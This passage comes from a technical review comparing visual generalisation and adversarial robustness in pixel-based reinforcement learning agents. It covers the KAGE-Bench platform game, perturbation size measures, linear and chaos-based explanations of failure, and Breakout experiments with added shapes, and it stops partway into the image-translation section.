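# Small Visual Changes and the Failure of Reinforcement Learning Agents: Robustness and Generalisation Compared

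## How an agent acts from pixels, and what robustness and generalisation mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Over many episodes of play, training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. When the information is an image, such as a video game screen or the view from a robot's camera, the agent is usually a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a choice of action.

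Such agents can play well and still lose nearly all of their score after a change to the picture that a person would ignore, such as a few rectangles added to the screen of the Atari game Breakout. Some researchers study this by measuring an agent's average performance when the game looks different from how it looked in training. Others compute changes to the image that make one particular agent fail. Both groups use the word "robustness", but not always with the same meaning.

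### State, rendering, policy and return

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple platform game to study visual change. The agent controls a figure that runs to the right across a two-dimensional landscape and has to time its jumps. At each step, the agent receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and picks one of eight actions, the combinations of left, right and jump. It earns reward for reaching new ground and receives a small penalty for every jump, every time step and every step without progress. A run counts as a success once the figure has covered 490 units of distance, and a near-perfect run covers about 500.

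The state is the set of numbers inside the simulator that fix what can happen next: where the figure stands, how the ground lies ahead. The agent never receives those numbers. A separate process, the rendering or observation function, turns the state into an image, and it is here that the background, the colours and the lighting come in. The policy is the rule, in this case a neural network, that turns the image into an action (or into a probability for each action). The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. With $\xi$ for the visual settings of the renderer and $\pi$ for the policy, the expected return is

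$$J(\pi;\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent receives observations instead of states, the process is partially observable. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a contextual decision process, in which a context, such as a level number or a list of visual settings, stays fixed within an episode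 but may change between episodes. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another.

In general, a context may alter anything except the set of actions. A visual shift is the special case in which it alters only the rendering, not the dynamics or rewards. If a new level has wider gaps as well as a new background, the score may fall only because the level is harder. Cherepanov and colleagues avoid this problem by changing a single rendering parameter between training and test.

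They also prove a simple result about agents that respond to the current image alone. The rendering can affect the return in only one way, by changing which action the agent takes in each state. If $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ is the probability that state $s$ produces image $o$, then the agent's behaviour in terms of states is

$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_{o}\pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

and running $\pi$ in the re-rendered game gives exactly the same return as running $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game. Suppose that just before a gap the network jumps with probability 0.98 when the background is black and 0.10 when it is purple. The gap is as wide as before and gravity pulls as hard. In effect, though, a different player has taken over the controls, and a bad one.

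### An average and a minimum

Those who study visual generalisation choose a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of test renderings, for instance an equal chance of each of 128 background images, and report the average:

$$J(\pi;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big]$$

The distribution does not depend on the policy. Two networks with different weaknesses face the same backgrounds.

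The adversarial version replaces the average with a minimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model it as follows. An adversary $\nu$ alters what the agent observes, while the environment carries on from the true state. The adversary may only pick from a set of permitted alterations, which for images usually means every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The agent's worst-case performance is then

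$$J_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\nu}\;J(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\nu(o)-o\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every image }o$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy fed with altered images. The limit $\varepsilon$ is essential. An adversary with no limit could send the same blank screen in every state, and failure would then tell us nothing about the network.

The minimum is taken after the policy is chosen, so each network faces the alterations that hurt it most. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary partially observable process therefore cannot express the problem, since it fixes the observation probabilities in advance. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) likewise describes a two-player zero-sum game in which the agent's observations depend on the adversary's strategy. If the adversary is fixed, however, the difference disappears, because a policy and a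 fixed $\nu$ merge into a single policy, just as a policy and a fixed renderer do in the platform game.

The average and the minimum can differ greatly. An agent that scores 100 under 999 out of a thousand renderings and 0 under the other has an average of 99.9 and a minimum of 0. A high minimum does guarantee a high average, but only over the same set of changes. Changing a background from black to purple falls far outside any small $\varepsilon$, so a guarantee within that limit does not cover it.

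### How the change is chosen and how large it is

The word "robustness" covers tests that differ in how the tester picks the change and in how large the change is. The tester can fix the change beforehand, sample it at random, or optimise it against the policy under test, and can combine any of these methods with a change of any size.

| How the tester picks the change | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
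| Fixed beforehand | Shift the picture by one pixel, or rotate it by 1.4 degrees | Turn every hue by 180 degrees, or replace a black background with noise |
| Sampled at random | Add faint random noise, drawn afresh for each frame | Draw the background from 128 images |
| Optimised against this policy | Use the network's gradients to find a damaging change within $\varepsilon$ of each frame | Search the 128 backgrounds for the one on which this policy scores lowest |

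Most work on visual generalisation falls in the upper right of the table and most work on attacks in the lower left, so comparing the two varies both of the table's dimensions at once. Comparisons within a column are cleaner because they hold size roughly constant. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes one such comparison, in which early attack studies compared worst-case changes with random Gaussian noise.

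A one-pixel shift belongs in the top left cell. It is small, like an adversarial attack, but the tester chooses it without examining the network, as with a distribution shift. If an agent's performance collapses under such a shift, neither of the usual explanations applies, because nobody searched for the agent's weak spot and the image is almost the same as in training.

Korkmaz (2023) formally distinguishes optimised changes from fixed ones in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*. An optimised, or policy-dependent, change is a function of the state and the policy, $\xi(s,\pi)$. A fixed, or policy-independent, change is a function of the state alone, $\xi(s)$, and counts as harmful only if it harms every policy in a given set. (Korkmaz uses $\xi$ for a change added to the image, while Cherepanov and colleagues use it for a list of renderer settings.)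 Both kinds must keep the altered image within a stated perceptual distance of the original and reduce the return below a stated fraction of its value without the change.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. Korkmaz lists a different setting for each Atari game, with rotations from 1.4 degrees in BankHeist to 5 degrees in TimePilot. A tester who tries several angles on a trained agent and keeps the most damaging one has run a crude search. Similarly, Cherepanov and colleagues chose their 34 pairs of training and test renderings after a pilot sweep had shown which parameters break a standard agent, though they kept some harmless ones as a check. The pairs stay the same for any network trained afterwards, but their selection reflects known weaknesses of that type of network.

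### Competing uses of the word

Kirk and colleagues describe worst-case robust reinforcement learning as a "sub-problem" of generalisation. Its methods maximise the minimum performance over a set of perturbed environments, each of which can count as a context. The work they refer to mostly perturbs the dynamics rather than the image, but the idea also applies to changes in the image. If each permitted function $\nu$ is treated as one context, constant for the episode, then generalisation is the average performance over a set of contexts, and the adversarial version is the lowest performance over such a set.

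Zhang and colleagues distinguish robustness from generalisation. They test their own method against strong attacks, and they describe another group's method, which smooths the policy in much the same way, as aimed at generalisation "instead of robustness". Two nearly identical training methods can therefore be classified differently, depending on the test the researchers had in mind.

In a 2023 paper, Korkmaz argues for a broader notion of robustness that includes natural changes as well as attacks. In the later survey, Korkmaz classifies attacks on the image as ways of assessing generalisation, which is similar to Kirk's classification. Cherepanov and colleagues use the term "visual robustness" for a setting with no adversary.

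None of these usages is wrong, and Kirk's broad usage is mathematically sound. The narrower terms are safer for interpreting experiments, because an agent's average and worst-case performance can move in opposite directions. Visual generalisation is average performance under renderings not used in training. Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst change within a stated size limit.

### Three ways to measure a small change

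Whether a visual change is small depends on how its size is measured. Atari agents commonly receive greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If 24 pixels change by 0.5 each, the largest single difference is 0.5, and the Euclidean size, the square root of the summed squared differences, is $0.5\times\sqrt{24}$, or about 2.45. If all 7,056 pixels change by 0.01 each, the largest difference is 0.01 and the Euclidean size is $0.01\times 84=0.84$.

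The patch of 24 pixels is fifty times the size of the faint overall change when measured by largest difference, but only about three times when measured by Euclidean size. If the overall change is raised to 0.03, its Euclidean size becomes 2.52, slightly more than that of the patch, while its largest difference is still only 0.03. An attack with a small limit on the largest difference can therefore change the whole screen faintly but cannot draw a visible dot, while a limit on Euclidean size allows either.

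Both of these pixel norms can be large for movements that a person would barely notice. If a white block 20 pixels high on a black background slides sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn white and 20 turn black. The largest difference is 1, the maximum possible, and the Euclidean size is about 6.3. By either norm, this is a much bigger change than the other two.

Perceptual distance is an attempt at a better measure of how much an image has changed. Korkmaz uses the usual version, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through a vision network and records the activations at several layers. At each layer it normalises and weights the activations, takes the squared distance between the two images, and averages this over all positions. It then sums these averages over the layers. In BankHeist, Korkmaz measured a perceptual distance of 0.049 for a shift of one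 pixel in each direction and 0.052 for the 1.4-degree rotation. The distance was 0.066 for an optimised attack on the same game and 0.167 for a blur that replaces each pixel with the median of its 5-by-5 neighbourhood. By this measure, the shift and the rotation do count as small changes, as does the attack.

The vision networks behind LPIPS were trained on photographs, which look little like frames from an old Atari game. LPIPS values are therefore probably better for ranking changes within a game than for proving that nobody would notice a change.

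Limiting the distance between the original and altered frames, by any measure, also does not guarantee that the altered frame keeps the information the agent needs. In Pong the ball covers only a few pixels, so erasing it is a tiny change in perceptual distance and a modest one in Euclidean distance, yet it removes the one thing the player needs to see. A policy that fails on that frame does so because it lacks information, not because it is fragile. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe the permitted alterations as neighbouring states that leave the observation inaccurate but still meaningful. A limit on distance is a convenient proxy for that condition.

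### Measuring the loss, and what a gap of zero can hide

The generalisation gap is performance on training renderings minus performance on test renderings:

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=J(\pi;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})-J(\pi;\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})$$

In the platform game, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its return fell from about −118 to about −936 when averaged over ten changes of background, a gap of 818. This gap is hard to interpret without knowing the game's scoring, and it cannot be compared with a gap from another game.

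Relative loss of success, the fall in the success rate divided by the success rate in training, does not depend on the scoring. When Cherepanov and colleagues applied image filters such as changes in brightness or hue, success dropped from 0.83 to 0.11, a relative loss of about 87 per cent. The distance the agent covered fell by only 12 per cent. It still ran to the right but mostly failed to finish, so distance alone would have made the problem look mild. These results are also better than a user could expect, because the researchers recorded the best value each measure reached at any point in a training run, separately for the two renderings, whereas a user has to choose one version of the network.

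Normalised impact is the usual measure for Atari games, where minimum scores differ. Korkmaz defines it as

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{score}_{\text{min}}}$$

where the last term is the lowest score the game allows. Pong runs from −21 to +21. An agent that falls from 21 to 0 has lost 21 of a possible 42 points, an impact of 0.5. Division by the clean score alone would report a total loss, although the agent is drawing its matches.

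All three measures record how much performance an agent loses, so an agent that performs badly to begin with can do well on them. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy which acts at random is likely to have a generalisation gap of 0. In the platform game, a policy that simply holds down right and jump, whatever the picture shows, succeeds in 59 per cent of runs. Its return is very poor, around −5,000, because the game deducts points for every jump. But no change of background can affect it, and neither can an adversary, however large the permitted change, so its gap, relative loss and normalised impact are all zero.

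Zhang and colleagues show the adversarial case in a toy environment with three states. The policy that is best without an adversary collects no reward once an adversary swaps the observations, while a random policy still collects some.

The gap is still useful. Kirk and colleagues consider two algorithms, one with a higher test score and the other with a smaller gap. Because benchmarks seldom resemble the task an agent will be deployed on, a user may reasonably prefer the second algorithm, whose training performance better predicts how it will perform later. But a method can shrink the gap merely by making the agent worse in training. Kirk and colleagues advise reporting test performance first, with the gap beside it.

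## Theory: why a small change in the image can end in total failure

### A visual shift as a change of policy

For an agent that reacts only to the current image, re-rendering a game amounts to handing the controls to another player. Under renderer settings $\xi$, the network $\pi$ behaves like the induced state policy $\pi_\xi$, which averages the network's action probabilities over the images that the renderer may produce for each state. If $\mathcal{M}_\xi$ is the game as rendered and $\mathcal{M}$ is the game underneath, the result that Cherepanov and colleagues prove is

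$$J(\pi;\mathcal{M}_\xi)=J(\pi_\xi;\mathcal{M})$$

At each step, the renderer samples an image from the state, the network samples an action from the image, and the environment samples the next state from the old state and the action. The image affects later states only through the action, so we can replace the first two samples with a single sample from $\pi_\xi$ without changing the probability of any sequence of states and actions. The same argument applies to any other measure that depends only on that sequence, such as distance covered or success. The loss from changing the renderer is therefore exactly the difference in return between two state policies in the same game.

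The theorem requires that the dynamics and rewards stay the same and that the policy has no memory. The agents in the platform game meet both conditions, since they act on single frames. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together. The argument still holds for them if the last four states are treated as one and the renderer is deterministic. For a network with longer memory, the induced policy depends on the whole history. If the game chooses a background once per episode, each background has its own induced policy, and the average return is taken over these policies.

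Cherepanov and colleagues call the result "purely representational", and it does not predict how much an agent will lose. It holds equally for a swap between two background photographs, which cost their agent about a tenth of its successes, and for a swap from black to purple, which cost it more than nine tenths. A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows what a prediction would require:

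$$J(\pi_{\xi'};\mathcal{M})-J(\pi_\xi;\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\xi'}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}A_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $A_\xi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better or worse the agent does if it takes $a$ once and then returns to its old behaviour than if it keeps to the old behaviour throughout. (In an episode of limited length, the state includes the time left.) The expectation is over the states the agent reaches under the new picture. The loss therefore depends on how often the new picture changes the action, how much worse the new actions are, and which states they lead to.

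### A linear score and the directions that training leaves free

A single decision is enough to show how a faint change of picture can alter an action. Suppose an agent jumps whenever the score $w\cdot x+b$ is positive, where $x$ lists the 7,056 pixel values of an 84-by-84 image, $w$ gives a weight to each pixel and $b$ is a constant. Adding $\delta$ to every pixel moves the score by

$$\delta\sum_i w_i$$

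Each pixel's contribution may be tiny, but there are 7,056 of them.

Suppose every training image has the same total brightness $B$. This is roughly true of a game in which a few objects of fixed size move across a black screen. Adding a constant $c$ to every weight then raises every training score by $cB$, and lowering $b$ by $cB$ cancels the rise. The altered network behaves identically to the original on every training image, so no amount of such training data can favour one over the other.

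Networks that play identically at the original brightness may behave very differently once the picture gets brighter. In one example, the average pixel value is 0.1, so $B=705.6$, and the original network has weights that sum to zero and training scores between −0.5 and 0.5. One copy has $c=0.001$ and another has $c=-0.001$, with $b$ corrected in each so that both still play exactly as the original does. If every pixel then becomes brighter by 0.1, the first copy's scores rise by about 0.71 and the second's fall by the same amount. The first copy then jumps in every state and the second never jumps, while the original plays as before.

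Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a network, does not resolve the ambiguity. Each update adds a weighted sum of training images to $w$ and the sum of its coefficients to $b$. No update therefore moves along the direction that trades $c$ against $b$, so the random starting value in that direction remains at the end of training. A penalty on the squared weights does resolve the ambiguity, because among networks that differ only in $c$, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights add up to zero. The score is then unaffected by any uniform change in brightness.

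Added shapes can cause failure through the same kind of gap in the training data. If a pixel is black in every training image, its value is always zero, so its weight never changes from its random starting value. A rectangle drawn over a region that was always black makes all those untrained weights affect the score at once. This applies less directly to a convolutional network, which reuses the same filters across the screen, but such networks usually end in layers that have separate weights for separate positions.

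A real policy is not linear, but many networks are linear over small regions of their input, and within one region the same arithmetic holds with the network's gradient in place of $w$. For a change as large as a new background, the linear example is only a guide to what can go wrong.

### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose next that a tester knows $w$ and may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is to move every pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight, and it shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ on each pixel mostly cancels out. The standard deviation of its effect on the score is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all weights have the same absolute size $a$, the ratio of the two is

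$$\frac{\varepsilon\,n\,a}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,a}=\sqrt{n}=\sqrt{7056}=84$$

The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, and it falls to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. Higher resolution makes the problem worse, since the ratio can grow with the square root of the number of pixels.

With $a=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the worst change moves the score by about 0.71, and one standard deviation of the noise moves it by 0.0084. If the score is −0.5, the agent rightly stays on the ground, but the worst change makes it jump. Random noise would have to land about 60 standard deviations from its mean to do the same, which will not happen in any feasible test. An agent can therefore perform perfectly on average under noise while its worst-case performance, for changes of the same size per pixel, is zero.

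Resistance to tiny pixel changes also does not guarantee resistance to a change in brightness. In that state, no change of up to 0.007 per pixel can make the agent jump, because 0.007 times the summed absolute weights is just under the 0.5 needed for a jump. Certified training aims to give a network provable guarantees of this type. But suppose that 55 per cent of the weights are positive and 45 per cent negative, so that they sum to about 7. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 then raises the score by about 0.7, and the agent jumps. The guarantee still holds, because this change is about 14 times larger than any it covers.

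Sensitivity to a uniform change in brightness depends on the sum of the weights, while sensitivity to an attack depends on the sum of their absolute values. Training can reduce one without reducing the other. A network with half its weights at +0.01 and half at −0.01 does not react to uniform brightening, but an attacker can still move its score by 0.71 with changes of 0.01 per pixel, a weakness that testing only brightness would miss.

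### How small errors end an episode

An episode can involve hundreds of decisions, and in some games one mistake is fatal. Suppose that an episode has 60 critical decisions, that a changed picture makes each of them fail with probability 0.05, and that a single failure ends the episode. The agent then survives with probability

$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

so about 5 per cent of episodes reach the end, although the agent still decides correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the failure probability is 0.01, about 55 per cent survive. An attacker who can choose the moment has an easier job still, because one success out of 60 opportunities is enough.

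The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a fixed visual shift gives little reason to expect that. A network that misjudges wide gaps against a purple background will probably misjudge all of them. At the same error rate per decision, 95 per cent of episodes succeed if all the failures fall in the other 5 per cent, but none succeed if every episode contains one state in which the network always fails. The consequences of a mistake matter just as much. Where an error loses only the reward of its own step, an error rate of 5 per cent reduces the return by about 5 per cent. The image filters in the platform game reduced distance by 12 per cent and success by 87 per cent. This looks like a case where most decisions stayed correct but a few critical ones did not, though Cherepanov and colleagues did not measure errors per decision.

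Errors can also grow without any further mistake. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens to trained control policies after one tiny disturbance. Their measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart:

$$d_t\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda_1 t}$$

Here $d_0$ is the tiny initial distance between the two runs, $d_t$ is their distance after $t$ steps and $\lambda_1$ is the exponent. The runs converge if the exponent is negative, but if it is positive, the distance between them grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. A distance that grows by 20 per cent a step, for instance, is about 9,100 times its original size after 50 steps. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if its maximal exponent is positive but the sum of all its exponents is negative, so runs separate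 while staying within a bounded region.

They trained policies with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks, three times each, and estimated the exponents by following disturbances of $10^{-4}$ over 1,000 steps. On all four tasks with a walking or running body, every algorithm produced chaotic motion. In one example, they changed a walker's initial torso angle by $5\times10^{-4}$ degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps and ended with clearly different total rewards, although neither the simulator nor the policy involved any randomness. On three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable motion. Dreamer V3 produced chaotic motion even on these tasks, but its rewards remained stable, so diverging motion does not always affect the reward.

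At least part of the instability comes from the policy rather than the body it controls. *GIFT* (2026) reports that further training for stability reduced the exponent by roughly a factor of ten for both SAC and PPO policies. On a humanoid walking task, a disturbance of $10^{-4}$ sent the original SAC policy's runs far apart, while the retrained policy's runs stayed close together. Young and Pugeault compared their agents with a controller that takes no action, and found that the controller had an exponent of zero on every task. This is weaker evidence, because a walker that takes no action presumably collapses and lies still.

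Both sets of experiments disturbed the state of the body, not the image, so they bear on visual change only indirectly. If one misleading frame alters one action, the body ends up in a slightly different state, and a chaotic system will amplify that difference even if every later frame is clean. Neither set of experiments measured the effect of a visual shift that lasts for the whole episode, which adds a new error at every step.

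### Cues that work only in training

The linear agent failed because its training contained no information about total brightness. An agent can also fail because it learned misleading correlations. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn to rely on parts of the image that correlate with progress in the training levels but are irrelevant to the game.

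Song and colleagues trained an agent on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling game. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer. This makes sense because the clock in a deterministic level is a good indication of where Sonic is and what he should do next. An agent that received only the scoreboard could still learn to reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Both gains are modest but exceed the standard deviation of 40 between runs. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and textures, and the unseen levels had different layouts, so the scoreboard accounts for only some of the poor performance.

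To study the effect in isolation, they kept the game's dynamics fixed and built each observation from two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ is the same in every level and outputs the information the agent needs. The function $g_\theta$ varies with the level $\theta$ and produces the decoration, and $h$ combines their outputs. Because $g_\theta$ also depends on the state, the decoration contains information about the state, but the way it encodes that information changes from level to level.

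The clearest results are for a linear quadratic regulator, a classic control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, in which the best action is a linear function $Ps$ of the state. Song and colleagues let the agent observe $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$ side by side, where $W_c$ is fixed, $W_\theta$ is random for each level, and both matrices preserve lengths. If the agent trains on one level only, every policy of the form

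$$K=\big[\,\alpha P W_c^{\top}\quad(1-\alpha)P W_\theta^{\top}\,\big]$$

chooses the best action, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In a new level $\theta'$ the same policy takes the action

$$\alpha Ps+(1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\theta^{\top}W_{\theta'}\,s$$

The first term is a fraction $\alpha$ of the right action, and the second is unrelated to it. The policy transfers only if $\alpha=1$. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) make a similar general point in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, that many policies may fit the data but few capture how the environment works.

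For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the part of the policy that reads the decoration, so a gap between training and test is unavoidable. The reason is similar to that in the brightness example, where the training data also left a direction unconstrained. If the weights start at zero instead, a short calculation gives $\alpha=\tfrac12$, because both halves of the observation predict the right action equally well and their weights receive equally strong updates. In experiments with longer episodes, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of decorative dimensions.

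This setting is simpler than any game. The decoration sits in its own part of the observation and never moves, and Song and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights attached to it would solve the problem trivially. They therefore repeated the experiment with neural networks and standard simulated control tasks, in one case turning joint positions and velocities into 84-by-84 images that were half decoration. Three convolutional networks ranked in the same order on these images as on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, and the largest generalised best. It was also the worst at memorising. When the agent received only the decoration, the smallest network could memorise 30 levels, while the largest could not memorise even two.

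The experiments support the mechanism better than they support any formula for the size of its effect. Song and colleagues tested several bounds from supervised learning theory, which estimate a network's generalisation gap from the size of its weights, and found that they predicted the gap very poorly. For example, adding layers to the linear policy shrank the true gap but increased the bounds.

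Spurious correlations of this sort do not explain every visual failure, though researchers often treat them as the general cause, and Cherepanov and colleagues mention this as a common explanation. An agent trained on a plain black background cannot learn a false cue from it, because the background is black in every state. Its collapse against purple looks more like the brightness example, in which training never tested how the network would respond. Song and colleagues themselves distinguish their setting from benchmarks whose changing backgrounds have little or no connection with progress. The remedies may differ too. Removing the scoreboard removes a false cue, but an agent trained only on black needs to train on other colours or be pushed in some other way to ignore them.

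### A bound through the distance between representations

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, try to bound the size of the loss directly. They split the agent into an encoder $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a policy that acts on the representation. At test time a function $f$ alters each image, for example by replacing the background with a video. (This $f$ is unrelated to the one that Song and colleagues use.) Suppose that the alteration never moves the representation by more than $\varrho$:

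$$\lVert\phi(f(s))-\phi(s)\rVert\le\varrho\quad\text{for every }s$$

Lyu and colleagues let $s$ stand for both state and image. If the physics and the starting states are the same in training and test, their bound for a fixed policy is

$$\big|J_{\text{test}}-J_{\text{train}}\big|\ \le\ L_r L_\pi\,\varrho\;\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action can change with the representation and $L_r$ limits how fast the reward can change with the action. These limits are called Lipschitz constants. The derivation takes one line per step: a representation that moves by $\varrho$ moves the action by at most $L_\pi\varrho$ and the reward by at most $L_rL_\pi\varrho$, and the last factor adds this up over the episode with discounting. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 100. The full theorem has further terms for differences in physics, differences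 in starting states and the limited number of training episodes.

There is a problem with the derivation. It compares rewards with and without the alteration along one and the same sequence of states, but an agent that takes a different action at one step is in a different state at the next. Their own assumptions allow a correction. Let $L_s$ and $L_a$ limit how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the action, let $L_\phi$ be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, and write $\nu=L_s+L_aL_\pi L_\phi$. The distance $d_t$ between the states of the two runs then satisfies

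$$d_{t+1}\le\nu\,d_t+L_aL_\pi\varrho,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t\le L_aL_\pi\varrho\;\frac{\nu^{t}-1}{\nu-1}$$

This adds a term to the bound of the same form as the one Lyu and colleagues derive for a change in physics, because a wrong push from the agent affects the body much as a gust of wind would.

The extra term may be tiny or enormous, depending on $\nu$. If the first displacement $L_aL_\pi\varrho$ is 0.0001 and $\nu=0.9$, the distance between the runs never exceeds 0.001. With $\nu=1.2$, the upper limit on that distance is about 4.5 after 50 steps and keeps growing. A positive Lyapunov exponent implies that $\nu$ is above 1, because two runs can separate by a factor of at most $\nu$ per step. Young and Pugeault found positive exponents for walking tasks from the same simulated family that Lyu and colleagues use. Their agents were different, so the exponents do not carry over directly,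 but they give good reason to doubt that the short version of the bound applies to a moving walker. The corrected version still holds, but for a chaotic system it soon exceeds the largest possible loss and is then useless as a prediction.

Lyu and colleagues tested a looser expectation than the bound, that methods which generalise better should have smaller representation distances. They did not compute the bound itself for any agent. They trained agents with six methods, recorded runs in the clean environment, altered the colours or backgrounds of the images, and measured how far the representations and actions moved. The movements were mostly largest for DrQ, which generalises poorly, and mostly small for SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise well. CURL and PAD were usually in between, but on a few tasks they moved further than DrQ.

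This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. Replaying recorded runs keeps the states fixed, as the proof does, so compounding errors could not show up. Distances between representations are also hard to compare across methods. Multiplying an encoder's output by ten and dividing the policy's first-layer weights by ten leaves the agent's actions unchanged but makes $\varrho$ ten times larger. Lyu and colleagues recognise that the methods differ in $L_\pi$, so they also report how far the actions move, which is the more informative measurement.

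Their check of the Lipschitz assumption is weaker. They plotted differences in action against differences in representation for 10,000 pairs of images, drew the steepest slope, and concluded that the condition holds because some slope always covers all the points. But any finite set of distinct points has a steepest slope, so the check could not have failed, and only the size of the constant matters. The assumption of smooth dynamics is also doubtful wherever a slight difference in timing determines whether the agent lands or falls, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory fails under abrupt changes that no constant limits. The theory also does not carry over directly to Atari games, where the agent picks the highest-scoring action from a list and an arbitrarily small change in the scores can switch the choice.

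They also overstate their result when they write that the gap can be small only if the representation distance is small. An upper bound shows that a small distance is sufficient, given the other constants, but not that it is necessary. A representation may move a long way in directions that the policy ignores without making the agent play any worse.

The same bound applies to visual generalisation when $\varrho$ is taken over a set of background videos, and to adversarial robustness when it is taken over every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. An encoder that keeps $\varrho$ small for one set may not keep it small for the other. In the linear example, where the score can serve as the representation, the network with equal numbers of positive and negative weights has $\varrho=0$ for every uniform change in brightness but $\varrho\approx0.71$ for attacks of 0.01 per pixel.

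## Experiments that change a game's picture in ways fixed beforehand

### Breakout with a few added shapes

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) trained an agent on the ordinary game with A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of the agent in parallel and pools their experience. The network received one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at a time and had a memory of earlier frames. Training stopped once the agent reached 300 points, which took 43 million frames.

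Four versions of the game showed extra shapes that had no effect on the ball, the paddle or the bricks. The first had a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the background. The second had a square that moved to one of three places every 1,000 steps, the third had green lines of different sizes, and the fourth had diagonal lines on the left. The last column of the table gives the scores after a second network had translated each frame back to the original style.

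| Version of Breakout | Score of the trained agent | Score with translated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 302 | not applicable |
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

Since the lowest possible score is 0, the normalised impact of every added shape is at least 0.99. The scores come from a test game with one trained agent, so the difference between 0 and 3 is not meaningful, but chance cannot plausibly explain a fall from 302 to 3. The result fits the theoretical account of weights that training leaves unconstrained, because the background of ordinary Breakout is black except where the ball passes. However, Gamrian and Goldberg did not examine the weights.

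They first tried to repair the agent by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on the altered game from the weights already learned. The runs updated all the layers, froze some, or reset some to random values. Each run lasted 60 million frames, and they averaged the results over three random seeds. Fine-tuning was never faster than training a new agent from scratch, and in some settings it was slower. With the fixed rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time and their scores varied widely.

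The failure of fine-tuning is strange if the trained network already knew how to play. Gamrian and Goldberg attribute it to overfitting. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that a fully trained policy has almost stopped exploring. If it keeps making the same wrong moves under the new picture, it seldom hits the ball and gets very little reward to learn from. Taken alone, the failure might suggest that the network had no reusable skill.

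### Translating the picture back

The translation experiment rules that out. Gamrian and Goldberg used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. They had no matching pairs of original and altered frames, so they collected separate sets from each version of the game by running an untrained agent. They then trained two translators, $G_1$ from altered to original frames and $G_2$ in the opposite direction, with the requirement that a round trip should return the starting image:
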